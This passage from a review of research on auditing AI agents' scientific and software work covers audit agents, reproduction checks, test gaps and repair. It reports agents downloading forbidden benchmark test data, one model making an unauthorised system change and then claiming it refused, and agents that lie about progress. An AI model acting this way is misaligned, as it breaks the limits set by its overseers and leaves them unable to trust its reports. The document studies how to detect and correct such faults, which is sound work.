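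A record is complete if it contains every fact an auditor might need, but it is searchable only if the auditor can also find the right fact and know what it refers to. The four cases suggest that a searchable record should put each value where the claim's subject would lead an auditor to look, label each result with its version, and keep each warning attached to the result it qualifies. Yin and colleagues' proposal to link each claim to an exact value would have helped with the changed numbers, but it might not have helped with the deleted warning, because an auditor following links from the report's claims would find no link for a sentence that had been removed.

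The comparison doesn't prove that organisation caused the whole difference. The three systems did different research and probably left different amounts of material. DiscoveryAgent's run had only four rounds and 38 queries, which may have been easier to search than 50 folders. The altered claims also differed in difficulty, though DiscoveryAgent kept its lead when Queen and colleagues compared claims that other models had rated as equally hard. A cleaner test would arrange one record in two ways and give both to the same auditor.

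### Scientists with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues then tested whether an audit agent would help human reviewers. They gave eight machine-learning researchers the same AI-generated paper about predicting how mutations change a protein's function. The paper came from an earlier DiscoveryAgent run and contained 36 planted errors. Language models had proposed 75 errors, and the team had removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could be expected to find in the time available.

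Each reviewer had one hour. Four received the paper and the code, and could use keyword search but no AI tools. The other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent they could question about all the material.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

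GPT-5.6-Sol matched the findings to the planted errors without knowing which group each finding came from. It repeated the matching five times with almost identical results, and the team settled two doubtful findings by hand.

Queen and colleagues summarise the result as 14 times as many valid errors, which is 3.50 divided by 0.25. The group without the audit agent found only one planted error in total, so finding a second would have halved the ratio to seven. The difference is still large for such small groups, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

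The group that did better had both an AI auditor and a fuller record, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reviewers with an AI assistant and only the code might have done almost as well. Reviewers with the checkpoints but no AI might have found little more than the first group, since an hour is a short time to read hundreds of saved files. Separating the two effects would require testing both of these groups. The study with altered claims suggests that the record helps an AI auditor a great deal, but it involved no human reviewers and compared the full record only with the report alone, not with the report and code.

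Even the better group found only about a tenth of the 36 planted errors. GPT-5.6-Sol had found nearly all the altered claims about variable stars, but it received a numbered list and had to give a verdict on every item. The reviewers had to decide which sentences and figures in a whole paper to check. Choosing what to check may be much of the difficulty in a real audit, and a team could reduce that difficulty by having a program extract every claim and send each one to the auditor.

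Findings that matched no planted error could still be correct, because an AI-generated paper may have faults of its own, but nobody established how many of these findings were real. This can be hard to establish even for computer code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) followed up 20 flags from an automated auditor on code labelled correct. In two cases, the code gave a different answer from the reference solution on an input taken from the auditor's finding. In nine it gave the same answer, and in the other nine the finding included no usable input, so the flag could not be confirmed or refuted.

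Reviewers could also challenge the audit agent's findings. In one session, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency in the paper. After the reviewer pointed to a figure that supported the original numbers, the agent found that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the objection.

### A leak traced to one round

Queen and colleagues used planted errors to test detection, but they also used an audit agent to recover from a real fault. The protein research used a public benchmark, ProteinGym, and DiscoveryAgent was instructed not to obtain the test data. In an early version of the run without a scientist's guidance, an audit agent examined how the system had come to use a stored set of predictions. It traced them to a download of ProteinGym's test data and identified the round in which the download happened.

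This kind of fault tends to improve a result, so a gate that looked for poor scores would not have stopped it. DiscoveryAgent has an automated reviewer for each round's work, but it comments on novelty, rigour and direction, and it reads the round's report rather than the underlying files.

The team tightened the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agents' code runs, then restored the checkpoint from the end of Round 5 and resumed at Round 6. The new sandbox blocked web addresses known to hold ProteinGym results, limited access to files outside the workspace, and ended any session that wrote there. Further audits found no access to test data in the rerun rounds or in a separate run that a scientist had guided. The final predictor from the repaired run ranked third among 113 methods on the test data.

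Returning to the end of Round 5 also cleared the agents' conversations and running summary of anything learned from the test data, while keeping the sound work from earlier rounds. Without the tighter sandbox, a restored agent could have ignored the instruction again.

Kosmos had the same problem in the protein task. It retrieved labels and scores from the internet during its run. Queen and colleagues, who ran it through its maker's website, left its result out of the comparison.

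As in EnviSmart's incident ISS-004, the team detected the fault, found its source and undid its effects. The download was fairly easy to trace because it left an obvious event in the log. The evidence that the repair worked is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the sandbox blocks only sources the team knew about, and the audits that cleared the later rounds used the same kind of agent that had found the leak. If DiscoveryAgent had obtained the data in a way the auditing agent does not recognise, both the block and the audits could have missed it.

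### Reports that agree with a faulty record

Queen and colleagues planted errors in the report and left the record unchanged, so every planted error contradicted something in the record. Their experiments therefore test whether an auditor can detect mismatches between a report and its record, but not whether it can detect errors in the record itself. The researchers say that the scores are not an absolute measure of scientific correctness.

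Suppose someone put the accident report through the test with 50 claims. If "accidents fell by 11 per cent" were altered to "15 per cent", a good auditor would find the count of 890 and flag the claim. But if the claim were left unaltered, the test would class it as correct, and an auditor who flagged it after noticing the 90 missing rows would lose marks for a false alarm.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* divides the work of a scientific auditor into three jobs: checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from the code, and checking the data. The accident report would pass the check on its result but not a careful check of its cleaning code. Each job needs its own way to establish the right answer. The study used numerical tests written by scientists to do this for the code, reran the code for the results, and planted faults for the data.

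Audits that compare a report with its own files can be even narrower. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an automated audit that checked a generated report's function names, settings, figures, scores and references against the saved files and found no substantive mismatch. For the references, the audit confirmed that each cited paper existed as a file and that the text cited it. A cited paper can pass both checks without supporting the sentence that cites it, so the study treats auditing individual claims as a separate task.

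Luo and colleagues' planted leaks were a different kind of test because the code and the altered logs agreed. The auditor could find the fault only by knowing that models should not be trained on test data, and its instructions told it to check for this. It flagged 83 per cent of the faulty projects. An auditor can therefore detect some faults in the record itself if it has a rule to judge the record by.

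Auditors may need expert knowledge to recognise an error in the saved record. In a DiscoveryAgent case study on genes and autoimmune disease, the system had to identify paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of a common ancestor. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as copies of one another, even though those letters label many unrelated molecules on the surface of cells. The error undermined the conclusion of that round and was found only in an audit after the run. The saved code made the grouping rule easy to find, but the auditor had to know how biologists name genes to recognise that it was wrong.

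## Studies of the errors that inspectors miss

An auditor with access to the whole record can still read a faulty artifact and approve it. Measuring how often this happens is hard because it requires knowing which errors the auditor missed. Several studies from 2026 therefore used planted errors or errors that another method had already exposed.

### Reading an analysis and working it out again

*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes test questions for AI agents in finance, law and other professions. Each question needs a reliable reference answer. One agent writes this answer as a full analysis built from quotations in public documents such as company filings. A second agent, the reproducer, writes its own analysis from the same quotations and a list of the values it has to determine, without seeing the first agent's conclusions. A third agent compares the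 two analyses item by item and traces any important difference to its cause.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary inspector could replace the reproducer, using 133 defects that reproduction had exposed, 56 in finance and 77 in law. They gave an inspector the uncorrected analyses and the evidence. A second inspector then read the first one's report and checked again. Both used the same model and budget as the reproducer.

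Together, the two inspectors found 76 of the defects (57 per cent). In another 15 cases (11 per cent) they questioned the right item but described the wrong problem, and they missed 42 (32 per cent). Many of the misses were serious, since repairing the defect had changed the main conclusion in 29 of the 42 cases. EnviSmart's auditor caught four errors out of four, but an auditor that misses a third of all errors would catch all four about one time in five.

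The inspectors caught most numerical errors, errors of scope and cases of missing evidence. They missed 16 of the 28 defects in which an analysis was internally consistent but the same evidence also supported another reasonable answer, compared with 26 of the other 105 defects. They also missed 7 of 12 conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

Suppose a company reports its profit both before and after a one-off legal bill, and an analyst has to say whether profit rose. The analyst takes the figure before the bill, quotes it accurately, subtracts last year's profit correctly and concludes that profit rose. A reader who checks each step finds nothing wrong, because the defect is that the analyst chose between two figures without saying so. A reproducer, which redoes the analysis, has to choose a figure itself. If it picks the other one, the two conclusions differ and someone has to ask why.

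In the accident job, an inspector might accept a script that discards rows with unknown codes, because this is a common way to clean data. An agent that wrote its own script to process the raw police files might keep those rows and count 980 accidents instead of 890. The agent that recounted the cleaned table also reproduced a result, but from data that already contained the error.

Reproduction in VADE can fail for the same reason. One banking question passed even though a source it allowed supported a different answer. The reproducer had worked only from the quotations selected for the question, so it could not detect that other evidence was admissible.

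The inspectors' 57 per cent does not show which method finds more errors overall, because the test included only defects that reproduction had caught. An inspector might notice errors that a reproducer repeats. In a separate experiment, the same model wrote 50 questions and reference answers directly from the sources, without the rest of the pipeline. Sixteen of the answers had defects; a review against the sources found 12, and only reproduction exposed the other four. The same two checks found defects in 4 of 50 finished VADE questions, so the pipeline reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

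Reproduction repeats work, so it fits poorly with Rasheed and colleagues' definition of auditability. VADE limits the repeated work by giving the reproducer evidence that another agent has already found, since finding it is a large part of the difficulty. The whole process still used a median of 24.4 million tokens per question, about a third of them for building, reproducing, reviewing and repairing the analyses.

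### Programs and models as auditors

Some checks need no judgement, so an ordinary program can do them with little compute. VADE's code rejected about 6 per cent of the agents' outputs in finance and 9 per cent in law because they contained a quotation that did not appear word for word in the source. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* compares such mechanical checks with a model auditor, GPT-5.6-terra, in three studies of scientific code, results and data, all with plans registered before the first model call. The auditor read each item several times, and an item counted as flagged if any reading raised a blocking objection.

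| What the auditor checked | Auditor | Faulty items flagged (%) | Sound items flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, with the whole problem as the task | Model, eight readings | 87.7 | 68.7 |
| Code, with one step as the task | Model, eight readings | 72.8 | 36.0 |
| Code, with one step as the task | Model, one reading | 61.7 | 19.8 |
| Results with a consistent error | Program | 0 | 0 |
| Results with a consistent error | Model, four readings | 92 | 16 |
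| Data | Program | 65.7 | 0 |
| Data | Model, four readings | 46.4 | 2.9 |
| Data | Program and model together | 80.0 | 2.9 |

The study of results used 74 correct programs, each packaged with a log, a results file and a short report, and paired each package with a faulty copy. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log did not all agree. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong value. A program that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 mismatches and none of the 25 consistent errors.

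The model flagged 23 of those 25, and its objection was sound in 21 cases. It usually worked out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. This small-scale reproduction caught errors that comparing the report with its files could not reveal.

The model also flagged 12 supposedly clean packages, but eight of them did contain accidental faults, such as a unit label that contradicted the code's documentation. Researchers therefore need to read an auditor's apparent false alarms before counting them as mistakes.

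In the data study, half of the 280 small tables contained a planted fault. The program applied rules written from the tables' documentation, while the model could also reason about what the values meant. In one table, the planted fault had changed the unit of the mean radius of three atoms. The model detected that the resulting mean of 1.6 picometres was impossible, because the radii spanned a range of 135 picometres.

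But the model flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled column. Finding those faults, like finding the missing accidents, requires comparing many rows. Together, the program and the model flagged 112 of the 140 faulty tables, about as many as we would expect if each missed faults independently of the other.

In the study of code, the auditor's results depended on its instructions. When the prompt gave the whole scientific problem as the task, the auditor flagged some correct programs because they solved only one step. Giving it only that step as the task roughly halved the false alarms, but it also caught fewer errors. The exact rates are uncertain because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct code.

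Rereading the same work also helped less than independent checks would have. In a further study of 110 short programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones, one reading flagged 10.7 per cent of them and eight readings flagged 30.0 per cent, while the share of correct programs flagged rose to 16.0 per cent. If each reading had an independent 10.7 per cent chance of catching each fault, eight readings would have caught about 60 per cent.

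Twenty readings by three models left 57 of the 110 programs unflagged. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the written instructions did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests required. This share is uncertain because one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. The finding still fits the VADE result, because in both cases readers had trouble finding errors where the instructions or evidence allowed more than one answer. More readings cannot settle such cases, so someone has to specify the right answer.

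Mechanical checks can also test the wrong thing. In another of the study's experiments, the auditor read the wrong program in all 384 readings. The automated gates all passed because they checked only that every condition used identical code, which was true. The agent running the study found the mistake while reading one of the programs alongside its test results.

### Tests that pass

Testing is also a form of inspection, and it can miss whatever the test's author did not think to check. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven coding systems writing or repairing security-sensitive Python code. They confirmed 170 cases, about one run in six, in which the code passed the available functional checks but had a security flaw.

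In one task, an agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Agents left out a necessary protection in 48.2 per cent of the confirmed cases and introduced a new weakness in 30.6 per cent. In the remaining 21.2 per cent, the protection was inadequate. Similar insecure solutions appeared in different systems, perhaps because all seven used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. That model dates from 2024, so current agents may fail less often.

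Bai and colleagues report that reviewer agents did not stop the 170 confirmed failures. This doesn't show how often such reviewers fail, because the count excludes flaws that a reviewer caught and repaired. The count is also probably too low, because the researchers examined by hand only the code that a security scanner or a risk score had flagged, and would not have seen flaws that both missed.

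A workflow's output can pass far more demanding tests and still contain errors. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had agents rebuild ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. The first of five stages turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests. The second produced a design, which a critic agent reviewed until it had no more objections. In the third, agents wrote the code one feature at a time and could not finish until every test passed.

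Shafique and colleagues then used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or altered input to make it crash or hang. The AI-written programs were typically at least as reliable as the human-written originals. They had fewer memory errors but were more likely to hang, for instance in an endless loop. The tests in the staged workflow had therefore missed some failures.

The tests came mainly from manuals, which describe what a program should do with sensible input and cover nonsensical input much less. Fuzz testing reaches some of the cases they leave out, and it can run automatically for a long time. But this kind of fuzz testing detects only crashes and hangs, so it would miss a search program that silently skipped one matching line. Shafique and colleagues also warn that agents can "hallucinate and even lie" without careful supervision, another reason to rely on test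 results rather than an agent's account of its progress.

### One clean run is a small sample

A test may also examine too little of what an agent changed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured damage by comparing a whole database before and after each run. The study ran nine models on 20 tasks in a simulated company, for a total of 2,128 runs. In one task, an agent had to wait for a committee's approval before changing the company's computer systems.

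The test supplied with that task checked only whether an incident had been reopened and whether the status of the change was still correct. Agents caused damage in 58 recorded runs, and the test passed all 21 in which they had altered something other than that status. In 12 of its 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the unauthorised change and then declared that it had refused. An auditor who relied on that declaration would have marked those runs as safe.

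No model caused damage in every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in the study, did so in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, or about 16 per cent. If *p* is the chance of damage in one run, the chance that *k* independent runs all look clean is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

When each run has a probability *p* = 5/32 of showing damage, a single run looks clean 84 per cent of the time, and four runs all look clean about half the time. An auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5 per cent.

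In the development part of the study, 13 combinations of model and task caused damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these combinations had an 80 per cent chance of looking clean. In the part with new models, only five combinations caused damage and the figure was 57.5 per cent, but Khurdi considers that sample too small to confirm the first result. The tasks were designed to produce damage in some runs and not others, so these rates don't show how common damage is in ordinary work.

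Repeated runs can reveal errors that depend on the agent's varying choices. Each run needs a fresh copy of the environment and a check that can recognise the damage, so repeating runs is practical in a simulation but harder in live work. Repetition won't expose an error that happens every time, such as the accident workflow's cleaning script always dropping 90 rows.

A successful run may also contain errors, which a label that records only the final success leaves out. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, looked for local errors that did not by themselves decide a run's outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro found at least one in 140 of 258 successful runs (54.3 per cent) and in 75.2 per cent of failed runs. Many were minor, such as a wasted click, and agents often corrected them or found another way to do the task. But of the 225 errors in successful runs, 51 went uncorrected and carried over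 into later work.

Two people audited 45 of the runs and found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, but only five of these appeared in both people's findings. Some misses involved evidence far apart in the trace, and in other cases it was unclear whether several symptoms counted as one error or more. Because nobody had a complete list of the errors, any detection rate based on one reader's list may be too high.

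### What the auditor gets to see

Two auditors given different information can find more problems than two who read the same material. In VADE, one reviewer sees what the person answering the question will see and judges whether the question has a single answer. A second reviewer also sees the reference analysis, the scoring rules and the source files. Among the finished finance questions, the first reviewer had sent back 21.2 per cent at least once and the second 44.5 per cent. Before the second review, no check could compare the question with its scoring rules, and mismatches between them were the most common reason for a repair.

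Human reviewers did not agree closely either. Two people with finance backgrounds checked 186 finished questions. One found substantive problems in 14 and the other in 5, and both flagged 4 of the same questions. One of them then re-examined all 15 flagged questions against the sources and confirmed problems in 12, so the reviewer who had flagged 5 must have missed at least 7.

On 50 of those questions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra each found all five problems that the human experts had found. Claude Fable 5.2 also raised nine false alarms, and GPT-6 Astra raised seven. Five problems are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result supports using a strong model for a first screening, as long as someone has time to check what it flags.

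Weaker models may be poor auditors even when they solve the tasks well. Chen, Lyu and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B to produce one finance question again and compared its output with the original at each of 81 steps. At one step, Qwen read about 20,000 of a document's roughly 25,000 characters and then reported that the text matched the source exactly. A gate could catch this mistake by checking the trace for how much the auditor had read.

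### From a flag to a repair

Detecting an error improves the output only if someone then corrects it. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemEAGLE, a multi-agent system that converts drawings of chemical reactions into records a computer can use. One observer reviews the choice of agents, and another compares each agent's output with the drawing to find faults such as a missing reaction or a label on the wrong molecule.

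A program discards any report from the second observer that would change the main body of a molecule, meaning the atoms and bonds of its largest part. This probably prevents many harmful corrections, because language models are much worse than specialist software at writing chemical structures. It also means the observer cannot get a structure fixed when the software misreads it.

If the observer finds that an agent's whole output has failed, it can request one rerun. It sends other serious problems as notes to the agent that assembles the final record. That agent checks each note against the drawing and then applies or ignores it, so an error that the observer correctly flagged can still go unrepaired.

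Chen, Leung and colleagues tested the system on 424 drawings containing 3,613 reactions. Its F1 score for exactly correct reactions was 82.2 per cent with both observers and 77.1 per cent without them. The difference measures detection and repair together, so it doesn't show whether the observers missed the remaining errors or the system failed to act on their flags.

Even with the observers on, about 18 per cent of the reactions in the output were wrong. A separate program estimated how likely each reaction was to be correct. It gave a medium or low rating to 99 per cent of the wrong reactions that still had an unfilled placeholder, but to only 86 per cent of those with a misread structure. A misread structure is a subtle error because it can still be a valid molecule.

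These ratings helped people decide what to check. When four chemists reviewed only the medium- and low-rated reactions, 35 per cent of the output, accuracy reached 96.6 per cent and the review took about four minutes per drawing. Reviewing everything raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent and took about 11 minutes. Records made by hand were 98.4 per cent accurate and took 34 minutes. Inspection worked well here because the reviewers could compare each record with the original drawing and correct it themselves.

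In other settings, finding more errors did not clearly lead to better work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested telling the auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover. This instruction raised the number of faulty programs flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

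Huang and colleagues measured the effect of repair more directly. They restored runs to the point of a known local error and continued each in two ways, keeping the faulty step or replacing it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the runs that originally failed now succeeded.

| System and type of task | Faulty step kept (%) | Faulty step corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
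| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0 | 47.2 |
| MathChat, multiple-choice questions | 1.0 | 42.0 |
| ChatDev, multiple-choice questions | 8.0 | 35.8 |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0 | 51.0 |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1 | 49.4 |
| Magentic-One, general assistant tasks | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| MrlX, research questions | 9.5 | 5.8 |

Correcting the step clearly helped in the first four rows, but the differences in the last three could be chance. The correction also brought in another model, which might have helped even at a step without an error. On the school mathematics problems, simply continuing from the same point rescued 42.1 per cent of the failed runs.

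Huang and colleagues also restarted Magentic-One's successful runs from a local error without changing anything, and only 36.7 per cent succeeded again. A team that tries a repair once therefore can't tell whether the repair made the difference, and needs to compare repeated runs with and without it.
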